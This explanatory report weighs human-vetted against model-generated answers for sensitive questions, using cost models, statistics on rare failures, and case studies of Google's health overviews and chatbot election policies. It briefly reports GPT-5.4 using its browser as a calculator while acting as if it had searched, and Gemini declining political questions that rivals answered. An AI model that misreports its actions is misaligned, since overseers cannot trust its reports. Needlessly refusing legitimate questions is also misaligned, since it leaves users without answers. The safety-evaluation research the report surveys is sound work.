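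A second check, on the draft reply, can catch some of the six. Xu and colleagues' chatbot applied its classifiers to the draft reply as well as the user's message. This helps with a vague request like "ok to double up for my back?", because a reply that names two painkillers is easy to recognise.

### Designs between full vetting and free generation

So far, people have approved every word the user receives. Several designs let a language model do more of the work while keeping some of that protection.

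The most cautious approach is to have a model write text in advance and a person approve it. *Inform the uninformed* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) took this approach with Rumi, a chatbot that explains consent forms to people taking part in online research. The team collected likely questions from 54 volunteers and built more than 200 question-and-answer pairs. GPT-3 then wrote five paraphrases of each question and five candidate answers, and the researchers checked all of them by hand. When Rumi's confidence was low, it suggested similar questions that it could answer. It answered 389 of the 449 questions that participants asked, but nobody checked its choice of answer for each question before participants saw it.

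A scripted conversation allows a more complete check. In *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support* (Cook, Peters and colleagues, 2024), two specialist physicians reviewed every path through the dialogue before any patient used it. They later read the patients' conversations and found no problems.

Alternatively, a model can pick passages from an approved document. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) used a small model to answer doctors' questions from a London hospital's guidelines. The model first chose a topic, then returned only the relevant line numbers, and the doctor saw those lines as the hospital had written them. The model therefore could not invent a dose, but it could still choose the wrong lines or leave out an important one.

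In automatic tests, the model found every line that the researchers considered relevant, but on average only 43% of the lines it returned were relevant. Doctors judged none of its 39 answers to set questions irrelevant, though one had a major omission. With the model, they got answers to three questions in about 34 seconds, compared with 90 seconds when they searched the guidelines themselves. A doctor can easily skip irrelevant lines on a page, but somebody using a smart speaker would have to listen to them.

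With templates, people approve a sentence and the model adapts it. The model might fill gaps, as in "Do not take [medicine] with [medicine]", or reword the whole sentence. *Project Hermes* (2026) describes a health-monitoring system in which a model rewords approved questions about symptoms to suit the conversation. Software checks that the rewording contains the key terms, such as "blind spots", and uses the original if it doesn't. People also review a sample every week. This seems reasonable for questions, but it would be risky for advice, because "It is safe to take ibuprofen with naproxen" contains both key terms and would pass the check. For the painkiller feature, code should fill the gaps from a table of approved pairs, because approving the template does not make every combination true.

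Calculations suit a different arrangement, in which the model passes the arithmetic to a program that people have tested. *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (Kumar, Seifi and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that connects GPT-4o to eleven medical calculators. For simulated clinician requests in full sentences, the chatbot's replies were correct 86.4% of the time, compared with about 62% for GPT-4o alone. Wrong results fell from 16.8% of replies to none, and most of the remaining errors concerned which details the chatbot asked for.

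With medical shorthand, 2.4% of replies still contained a wrong result. All of these errors involved a score for the risk of a blood clot in the lung. The calculator worked correctly each time, but the model had entered the wrong values. People had checked the formula and the program, but not the model's choice of calculator, its reading of the patient's details or its explanation of the result.

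Limiting a model to approved sites or documents gives the least control over the words, because someone has vetted the publisher but the model still chooses the passages and writes the answer. That answer can draw on a good document and still be wrong. On a scale of 0 to 2, three people gave the answers of Farinas and colleagues' exam chatbot an average of 1.63 for sticking to the university documents but only 1.24 for being correct. The chatbot ran on a very small model, but when the team put the same questions to seven models of different sizes, size did not predict how good the answers were. Having a doctor edit each answer before sending it would give more protection, though users would have to wait.

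### Answers with exact quotations

A model can also be made to copy a supporting sentence from an approved document after each claim. Software can then confirm that the sentence appears in that document. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for medical questions.

A language model wrote 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each question was based on a particular subsection, so the guidelines should have contained an answer. Fourteen models received the same retrieved sections and had to write short answers with a quotation for every claim. Software checked the wording of the quotations, allowing for small differences in formatting. Another language model then judged whether each quotation supported everything in its claim. Two of the researchers independently labelled 70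 cases, and the model's judgments closely matched both sets of labels.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotations fully supported | Supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
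| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most models could copy quotations accurately, but they often claimed more than the quotations supported. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", while its quotation recommended the aspirin without a starting date. Such additions were by far the most common fault. Among roughly 7,000 claims with exact quotations, the judge found only two that the quotations contradicted.

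The last column shows what a model found when it searched for the missing evidence in the sections that the answering model had read. Most of the evidence was there, so the larger models had usually stayed close to the guidelines but had not quoted enough for a reader to confirm it. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, which explains part of the gap between them, but it also did worse on sentences of similar length. Explicitly asking for quotations to support every point helped most models but did not close the gap.

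For the painkiller question, this design guarantees that the quoted sentence exists in an approved document. Nobody has checked the sentence around the quotation, or whether the quotation is enough to justify that sentence. A product could remove any claim that a judge model considers unsupported, but that model will make mistakes.

An exact quotation can also mislead out of context, as Google's seizure snippet did. Zhang and colleagues' judge received only the question, the claim and the quotations. It would probably have passed a claim based on that snippet, because the quoted words fully supported it.

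## How does the number of users change the choice?

As with Alexa's jokes, vetting costs less per answer when more people use a feature. But any loss from giving users stock answers also adds up across more people, so popularity alone doesn't mean a feature should use vetted content. A simple comparison shows how these effects combine.

### A cost comparison

If one intent, such as "tell me a challenge to do", gets N requests a day, the router sends a share r of them (its recall) to the vetted route and the rest to an open route, meaning web search or free generation. Without vetting, all N requests would go to an open route, so vetting changes the answers to N × r requests a day.

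Let p_o be the chance of a harmful answer on the open route and p_v the chance on the vetted route. The vetted figure is above zero because editors miss things and software sometimes picks the wrong item. If a harmful answer costs H on average, vetting avoids (p_o − p_v) × H of expected harm per request. It may also make the answer less useful, because a fixed list cannot take the rain or the shoe exercise into account and sometimes holds nothing suitable. If u is the average loss, the net gain per request is

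(p_o − p_v) × H − u

Writing, checking and updating the collection costs M a day, however many people use it. Vetting is the better choice when

N × r × [(p_o − p_v) × H − u] > M

H, u and M must be in the same unit, usually money. If people prefer the writers' jokes to the model's, u is negative. The formula leaves out unrelated requests that the router captures by mistake, but a team can allow for them by raising u.

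The table uses invented figures. A harmful answer costs $100,000. The open route gives one per million requests, and the vetted route gives one per ten million. Recall is 98%, and upkeep is $2,000 a day. With these figures, vetting avoids 9 cents of expected harm per request.

| Requests a day | Daily gain from vetting if users lose 2 cents of usefulness per answer | Daily gain if they lose 10 cents |
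|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −$1,314 | −$2,098 |
| 100,000 | $4,860 | −$2,980 |
| 1,000,000 | $66,600 | −$11,800 |

More users spread the fixed cost of vetting over more requests, but they don't change whether a vetted answer is better for any one request. When users lose 2 cents, each vetted answer is worth having, and the feature needs about 29,000 requests a day to cover the cost of the editors. When users lose 10 cents, each vetted answer does slightly more harm than good, so a larger audience increases the total loss.

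When open generation is dangerous, it isn't a good choice even for a small product with too few users to justify paying for vetting. The team could instead license someone else's vetted collection, which lowers M, or leave the feature out.

### Rare errors at a million requests a day

If each request has a chance p of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in n independent requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model produces one harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63%, because some days have two or more and others have none.

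At this volume, even an error rate of one in 100 million gives about a 97% chance of at least one error in a year. A feature with 1,000 requests a day and an error rate of one in a million has only about a 31% chance, so its team may well never see one. The team running the more widely used feature should expect errors and have people ready to receive complaints and remove bad answers.

Rare kinds of user also become numerous at this scale. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated that this came to about 560,000 people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. By July 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

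The formula includes the expected harm from all these cases, but it treats H as fixed. In practice, one public failure can do far more damage than its direct harm. Livdahl's daughter was unhurt, yet the story was reported worldwide, and Amazon seems to have withdrawn many harmless challenges along with the dangerous one. Rare failures can also lead to lawsuits. OpenAI reports that a court has combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more. Journalists and lawyers probably take more interest in a product that many people use, so H is likely to rise with N. If so, the case for vetting grows faster than the number of requests.

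But vetting will not eliminate the failures. With recall of 98%, 20,000 of the million daily requests still reach the open route, where an error rate of one in a million produces about seven harmful answers a year. The true number may be higher, because routers tend to miss requests with unusual wording, and a model may also handle those requests worse.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a team tests the open route n times and finds no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × p ≈ 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

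In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without either can say only that the risk is probably below 1%. Similarly, showing that an assistant's error rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without an error. Reading that many answers at ten seconds each would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

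A model that meets the standard can also fail such a test. A model with a true error rate of one in three million is well within the standard, but it has a 63% chance of at least one failure in three million trials. A trial also counts as clean only if the checker would have noticed a bad answer, so using software that catches half of all harmful answers doubles the number of trials needed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drug studies, advising readers who see a report of no side effects to consider how thoroughly the researchers looked.

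Using 3/n in the cost formula as a cautious value for p_o can give absurd results. With 30,000 clean trials, the upper bound is one in 10,000, which implies $10 of expected harm per request if H is $100,000. With only 300 clean trials, it implies $1,000, so a team can strengthen the apparent case for vetting by testing less. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds can backfire when people use them in decisions, and recommend a candid estimate based on all the available information. For an assistant, that information would include the record of earlier models and similar features. The team can then check whether its decision changes across the plausible range of p_o.

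Vetted items don't need this kind of sampling, because an editor can read all hundred challenges. The rule of three still applies to the router and the matching software, which must handle an unlimited variety of requests.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

Since 2025, researchers have developed several ways to estimate rare failure rates with fewer trials. The most direct is to replay real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from past ChatGPT conversations, having a new model write a replacement, and using another model to check it for bad behaviour. Across several releases, the method's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

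*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that one fault in GPT-5.4 was 21 times as common as predicted. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Most of the largest prediction errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce. But the method could not measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a million requests a day, a fault at that rate would produce five harmful answers daily.

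Replaying past user requests as tests suits a narrow feature better than a whole chatbot. A feature with a million requests a day collects three million realistic test questions in three days, so the main difficulty is judging the answers accurately.

Researchers can also learn from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test question was to produce a bad reply, not just whether it did. They converted these probabilities to a scale on which the highest ones tend to lie along a straight line, fitted a line to the top ten, and extended it to estimate how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

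The line can mislead if real users ask a dangerous kind of question that the test set lacks. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. They propose training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. This worked well in small experiments but requires control over the model's training.

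Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe and collected its replies. If the altered model was 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, they counted that reply as one hundredth of a failure. This let them estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

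In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a model to write more secure code. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures either before or after the training, so they could not tell whether it had helped. Their method exaggerates the difference between the two versions in the opposite direction, which makes insecure code common enough to count, and then works back to the original rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, it estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000. Across all their tests, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

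These methods need access to the model's word-by-word probabilities or its internal workings, which a team that rents a model from another company may not have. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid building an altered model by focusing more of the testing on half-written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure, but they also need the model's internal signals to identify those replies.

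An estimate for one question may also be of little use for the next. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. A team can still get a much better value for p_o than the rule of three provides, but it is difficult to reliably estimate a risk of one in a million for a whole feature.

### Objections to the calculation

**Failures cluster on particular inputs.** Kim, Gu and colleagues tested small models on about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems (*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, 2026). In one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. If an assistant has a similar weakness on one subject, millions of clean trials on other subjects will not reveal it. An average of one failure a day could then mean no failures for months, then hundreds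 in an afternoon when a dangerous stunt becomes popular and children start asking about it.

Concentrated failures are easier to fix once somebody finds them. Kim and colleagues also used the pattern to focus their tests on risky inputs, which cut the number of trials by a factor of up to 156.

Messages within a conversation are not independent. OpenAI says its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, and a later account from the company adds that signs of risk may be spread across several messages. For a mental-health feature, it therefore makes more sense to count whole conversations than single requests, though the distinction matters much less for a feature that tells jokes.

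**Models are improving.** With the invented figures and a 2-cent loss of usefulness, vetting isn't worthwhile at any volume once the open route's error rate falls to three in ten million. Better models may also write more useful answers, which would raise u and further weaken the case for vetting. But the error rate doesn't fall steadily with every release. Williams and colleagues measured how often four successive ChatGPT models produced disallowed content between August 2025 and March 2026. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

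| Kind of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |

Some of these changes may reflect what users asked for, and the figures cover all kinds of conversation, so a joke feature could have a much lower rate. Focused work can also improve a model quickly, as when OpenAI estimated that one update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. A team should therefore measure p_o again whenever it changes models. It would need ten million trials with no failures to show, from trials alone, that the rate is below three in ten million.

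**Nobody knows what a harmful answer costs.** A team can partly avoid this problem by solving the formula for H. With a 2-cent loss of usefulness and a million requests a day, vetting is worthwhile if a harmful answer costs more than about $24,500. Deciding whether a child's electric shock is worse than that is much easier than giving it an exact price. At 10,000 requests a day, the threshold rises to about $249,000.

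*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget" instead, which sets an acceptable failure rate for each class of risk. A team could also limit the number of failures, for example to one serious injury a year. At a million requests a day, that allows about one injury per 365 million requests. A fixed number is easy to explain to the public, but it holds a large product to a stricter standard than ten small ones that together serve the same people and cause the same harm. The extra public harm from a failure in a large product may justify some of that difference.

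**Declining to answer can also hurt people.** If a vetted first-aid feature has no item about a particular burn, the user may do nothing or do the wrong thing. Suppose 10% of requests get no answer, and one in 100,000 of those people suffers a serious injury that an answer from the open route would have prevented. That is one injury per million requests, as many as the open route causes in the example. These cases belong in p_v, but a team can easily overlook them because people rarely share screenshots of refusals.

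**A mistake in a vetted item is repeated to everyone who receives that item.** If one of a hundred equally popular challenges is dangerous, about 9,800 people a day will hear it at the example's volume. The open route would take about 27 years to give that many harmful answers. To keep the vetted route's average error rate at the one in ten million assumed above, the dangerous item could be in use for only about five minutes a year.

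A mistake in a vetted item can reach thousands of people, which is a serious difficulty for the vetted route. An editor is unlikely to approve anything as obviously dangerous as the penny stunt, but is more likely to approve a balancing exercise that is safe for most children and risky for a few. A team can reduce the damage by having a second editor read each item and by offering new items to a small share of users first. An error that many people hear should also produce complaints quickly, and the team can then remove it completely by deleting one item. Language models can also repeat mistakes on a large scale, as the juggling problem shows, and it may take longer to find out which requests cause them.

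## What have search engines done with health and other sensitive questions?

Google has faced this choice with health questions for more than a decade. It has shown facts that doctors had checked and passages that software copied from web pages, and now it often shows a summary written by a language model. When Google decides not to answer a question directly, the user still gets a page of links, which is a much better fallback than a voice assistant's apology.

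### Doctor-checked panels and copied passages

In February 2015 Google announced that people in the United States who searched for a common illness would see a panel of basic facts, such as the usual symptoms and treatments and whether the illness was contagious. Doctors helped compile the facts, and doctors at Google and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, checked them. The panels soon covered several hundred conditions.

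This was vetted content in the strict sense. But Google organised the panels by illness, and people often search for something more specific. Someone just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer may want to know what to eat, which a general panel about the disease is unlikely to cover. Google could have asked its doctors for an answer about diet, then others about alcohol and flying, but it would soon have had the same problem as A.L.I.C.E.'s editors, with each new answer helping fewer people.

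Featured snippets cover far more questions, because software copies the passage from whichever page seems to answer best. Google's published rules prohibit dangerous snippets and medical ones that contradict expert consensus. Its software is supposed to block such snippets, and the company removes those it learns about later. The rules are sensible, but normally no person checks a snippet against them before it appears, and the seizure snippet of 2021 broke them.

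### AI Overviews and their limits

In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews across the United States. A language model reads pages the search engine found and writes a summary, which appears with links above the other results. Within days people were sharing strange summaries, including advice to eat rocks and to use glue to keep cheese on pizza.

Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from later that month, explains the answer about eating rocks. Hardly anyone had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before, and few pages dealt with the question seriously. The overview relied on a page that did address it, a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. An editor listing approved sites might well have included the company's, since it looks like a sensible source on rocks.

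Google responded partly by limiting when overviews appear. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions and added restrictions for searches where overviews were not helpful. It said it already aimed not to show them for hard news, where facts change quickly, and that it had refined the rules for health searches. It also reduced the use of satire and user posts. Most of these measures route some searches to the ordinary results instead of an overview.

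The same post reports that Google had found content-policy violations, such as harmful or obscene overviews, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That rate is low, but it is based on unique queries rather than searches, so one bad overview on a popular query counts once however many people see it. It also includes only the violations that Google found, and an overview can give a patient the wrong idea about a blood test without anyone reporting it or recognising it as a violation.

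### Two answers on the same page

Google said in 2024 that, in its own tests, AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on baby care and pregnancy. It cites a survey in which 85% of pregnant women had used Google for information about pregnancy, but only 42% said they had checked what they found online with a doctor.

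The researchers took questions from a public collection of Bing searches and wrote variations of some of them. On 8 and 9 April 2025 they ran 1,508 questions on Google from an address in New York, and people then judged the answers.

| | AI Overviews | Featured snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that produced one | 84% | 33% |
| Answers that were highly relevant | 97% | 89% |
| Answers that suggested consulting a health professional | 11% | 7% |

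Both kinds of answer appeared together on 322 results pages, and about a third of these pairs were inconsistent. The numbers differed in 18.7% of all pairs, and in 57% of pairs for questions beginning with "when". Another 11.8% had some other mismatch, such as one answer including a condition that the other left out. Only 1.8% contradicted each other outright, such as "safe" against "unsafe".

The audit did not establish which answer was wrong in each pair. Good sources may differ about how long baby acne lasts, but a difference could matter a great deal if one answer about eating feta in pregnancy leaves out a condition that makes it safe. It is harder to interpret the lack of advice to see a doctor, because there is no agreed standard for which questions need it, and a warning on every answer would soon lose its effect.

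The researchers also tested whether the overviews slanted their answers to match a question's wording. They asked some questions in three versions, such as whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them and whether it is unsafe, and found no evidence of slanting.

They also found 157 overviews, about one in nine of those Google had generated, that were in the page's code but hidden from users. On average, these were much worse than the visible ones. About 16% had low relevance, compared with 1% of visible overviews, and only 31% agreed with the snippet on the same page, compared with 67%. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google may have checked the finished text, or it may have applied a rule about the subject after the model had already written something.

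A product team could use this approach and also compare the answers. If the generated summary and the copied passage give different numbers, the software can show only the links. This check would take few resources, though it would not help when both answers are wrong in the same way.

### The January 2026 removals

In early January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation in which it showed Google's AI health overviews to charities, medical experts and patient-information groups. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* summarises their objections. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another overview listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which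 the head of a cancer charity said was completely wrong. The mental-health charity Mind objected to summaries about psychosis and eating disorders.

According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*, the Guardian described the overviews about liver tests as "masses of numbers" with little context and no adjustment for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts feared that someone with liver disease might see a result within the supposed normal range and put off further care.

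Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" but that, from what it could see, the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. The Guardian found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, which made the dispute hard to settle. If the text had been fixed, Google and its critics could at least have agreed on what it said. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that this is a general problem. When AI health advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the company's own systems, so independent researchers cannot measure the harm.

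On 11 January the Guardian reported that overviews had disappeared for two searches, one about normal results for liver blood tests and one about normal results for liver function tests. TechSpot notes that slight variations of the searches still produced overviews, and that Google had left up several other disputed summaries about cancer and mental health. Storyboard18 reports that some hours after the Guardian's report, none of the variations tested still produced an overview. Google still invited users to ask the same questions in AI Mode, its more conversational form of search. Gizmodo found that by Tuesday morning, short excerpts from ordinary web results appeared where the overviews had been.

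Google would not comment on individual removals. It told Gizmodo that clinicians on its staff had looked at the examples and considered many of them "not inaccurate", with good websites to back them up.

The clinicians and the critics could both be right about the liver tests. Every number in a summary may match a hospital's website and the summary may still mislead, because a normal result for one person may not be normal for another. The pancreatic cancer advice is harder to defend this way, since the charity objected to the recommendation itself.

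A vetted answer about liver tests could be a short statement that normal ranges vary between laboratories and patients, that people should use the range printed on their own report, and that even a normal result does not rule out liver disease. Clinicians would have to approve it only once, and it would serve everyone who asked the question in similar words. It would be less satisfying than a table of numbers, but users could still find the numbers in the links below it.

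### Why removing queries works like a blocklist

Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed AI Overviews only for specific flagged phrases. This is a blocklist, so a patient who types "are my liver numbers ok" still gets whatever the model writes unless someone has flagged that wording too.

The list also blocks questions rather than faulty answers, so the same bad advice about fat might still appear in reply to a differently worded search, such as one for recipes for someone with pancreatic cancer. Because the summaries vary, an overview that looks fine when a reviewer checks it may be wrong an hour later. Blocking individual queries makes sense as an emergency measure, since it takes effect quickly and leaves the user with ordinary results, but the company can't learn from it how many similar answers remain.

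In 2024 Google said that it works on updates that help with broad sets of queries and does not simply "fix" them one by one. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reworded liver searches disappeared because of such an update or because Google's staff added more phrases after reading the newspaper.

A broader rule would withhold the overview whenever the router recognised a request to interpret a blood test. This would cover wordings that nobody has listed, but it would still fail when the router missed such a request. Google could go further and use an allowlist, showing direct answers only for medical intents that its clinicians had covered, as the 2015 panels did. Many people would then have to read several pages to answer a simple question, and some would misunderstand what they read or give up.

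### Good sources and faithful summaries

The January episode concerned a handful of searches that journalists had chosen. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used a much larger sample of 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States in 19 categories. Software collected the searches over 40 days from 13 March 2026 and ran them on Google. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

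Health searches produced overviews 26.6% of the time. An analysis by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, cited by Search Engine Journal, found a rate of 44.1% for medical searches, and the baby-care audit found 84%. The wording of the searches probably explains much of the difference, because the baby-care audit used only full questions, while trending searches are often just a name or a couple of words. If so, a parent who types a whole question is much more likely to get a generated answer than someone who types a keyword.

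The researchers then had a language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the pages its overview cited. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and, after discussing their few disagreements, accepted 98.

| Result of the comparison | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The cited pages supported the claim | 89.0% |
| No cited page mentioned it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicted it | 2.7% |
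| The cited pages disagreed with each other | 1.4% |

Altogether, 11.0% of claims lacked proper support, though some of this comes from the method. The software did not read videos or social media posts, and if these supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed before the software could check them. An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, one overview named a real ticket seller that its sources did not mention.

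Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, though about one health claim in twenty still lacked support. The researchers suggest that Google may apply stricter checks to health. However, the figure is based on only 74 health overviews, because half the trending searches were about sport.

Xu and colleagues also scored the cited websites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1, using ratings by experts and the public. The sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. Much of that gap came from social media and video links further down the page. The first link alone scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources.

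They conclude that the quality of the sources and the faithfulness of the summaries were largely independent, so citing better websites did little to stop the model from adding claims that those websites did not contain.

Their averages by topic fit this less well. In the five topics with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies), the cited sites had above-average credibility. Shopping was below average on both measures. But topics differ in many other ways, and Google may treat some more carefully, so these averages cannot show that credible sources make summaries more faithful.

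There is also a good reason to expect the two to be separate. The credibility of a website depends on how well its publisher gets the facts right, whereas faithfulness depends on what the model does with the page afterwards. As a rough approximation,

chance that a claim is correct = chance that the source is right × chance that the summary reports it faithfully

Suppose, to use invented figures, that pages from the open web are right 90% of the time, pages from approved medical sites are right 99% of the time, and the model reports either kind faithfully 95% of the time. Restricting the model to approved sites would raise the share of correct claims from about 86% to 94%, removing more than half of the errors. Even a list of perfect sites could not raise it above 95%, so improving the list further would achieve little. The team would instead have to improve the summaries, for example by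 quoting the source word for word, or have people approve the answers.

The test used by Xu and colleagues would probably miss the fault that experts found in the liver summaries. It checks each claim against its source separately, so a list of correctly copied ranges would pass even if the summary left out a note about the patient's age. A reader who clicked through to the source might see the note, but overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% in a randomised experiment that Xu and colleagues cite.

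Approving publishers is still useful. The Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* presents an open letter from 115 British health charities and other organisations about possible misinformation. The forum also runs a quality mark for health information, which a product team could use as a basis for a list of approved sources.

### Later changes at Google

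*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) describes documentation that Google has since published, in November 2026. The system first checks that the ranked results are relevant and gives excerpts from them to the model. The model may run further searches on parts of the question. It then writes a response from what it has found, with links to pages that support the response. The further searches probably explain why almost 30% of the websites cited in Xu and colleagues' sample did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. The documentation also covers checks that Google makes before it shows a response.

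*Google defende monitoramento contínuo para evitar falhas de IAs médicas* (Fraga, 2026) reports that in the same month Google published a framework for evaluating health AI that combines automated tests with review by medical professionals. The framework brings doctors back into the process to help judge how well a system performs, whereas in 2015 they checked the facts that users would read.

Google extended AI overviews to France on 22 July 2026. Mendès France (2026), in *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google*, tested them on health subjects and found that all 24 recommended a book on Lyme disease by Christian Perronne without any warning. One called it a major work. Perronne lost his post as a hospital department head in 2020 over public remarks that his employer called unworthy, and he defends an account of chronic Lyme disease that 24 medical societies reject.

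This is a small test by a critic of conspiracy theories, but it shows that a health question can look like a request for something to read. A search for "book on Lyme disease" might not trigger the safeguards that a question about symptoms would. A vetted reading list would avoid the problem, but few people ask for one on any particular illness.

Google also has a growing commercial interest in these pages. Xu and colleagues saw no advertisements inside overviews in the spring of 2026. Schwartz reports in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (2026) that by October, advertisements in overviews and AI Mode could include certain pharmaceutical products. Google may now lose some revenue when it withholds an overview from a search about a medicine.

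### Election questions

Before the 2024 elections, AI companies were more cautious about voting than about health. Google restricted its Gemini chatbot to decline many election questions and suggest using Google Search instead. When Americans asked OpenAI's ChatGPT how or where to vote, it directed them to CanIVote.org, a site run by a national association of state election officials. Anthropic showed users of its Claude chatbot a link to a non-partisan voting guide.

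For questions about voting procedure, a link is often better than a generated or vetted answer. Registration deadlines differ between states and may change shortly before an election, so an answer approved in August could be wrong by October. Election officials keep their own pages up to date. The assistant needs only a short allowlist of links and a router that sends these questions to them.

Gemini refused questions about much more than election procedure, so its users went without more answers. A question about what a candidate has promised often has a factual answer, even though there is no official page to link to. In March 2025 TechCrunch found that Gemini was still declining political questions that rival chatbots would answer. The companies may have changed these rules since, so the 2024 policies are a poor guide to what chatbots told voters before the November 2026 midterms.

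The best recent evidence on Google's search results again comes from the study by Xu and colleagues. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of searches about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government, compared with 13.7% overall. The researchers see this as a sign that Google limits Overviews on sensitive subjects, which would match the company's stated policy. But the rate was 9.8% for sport and only 3.5% for beauty and fashion, where Google has no obvious reason for caution. Some of the difference may come from how people word their searches.

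Filtering by topic would also miss political questions that do not look political. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) present research on such searches in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*. Their article opens with someone who hears on a bus that the council is planning "15-minute cities" and looks the phrase up. The term comes from urban planning, so a router might reasonably handle the search the same way as a question about bus timetables.

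## Do vetted answers to medical and mental-health questions serve people better?

The evidence is mixed on whether vetted answers to medical and mental-health questions serve people better. Written replies may appeal for a mental-health chatbot because some of its users are in distress and it cannot fall back on links as a search engine can. Checking stops some dangerous replies, but experts also make mistakes when they write answers, and advice that suits most people can be wrong for a particular patient.

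### Two versions of Woebot

The chatbot Woebot led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches them to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. In October 2023 its maker, Woebot Health, began a trial comparing prewritten and generated replies. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports that 160 American adults used one of two randomly assigned versions for two weeks. Of these, 79 used a rules-based version and 81 used a version in which language models wrote some of the replies.

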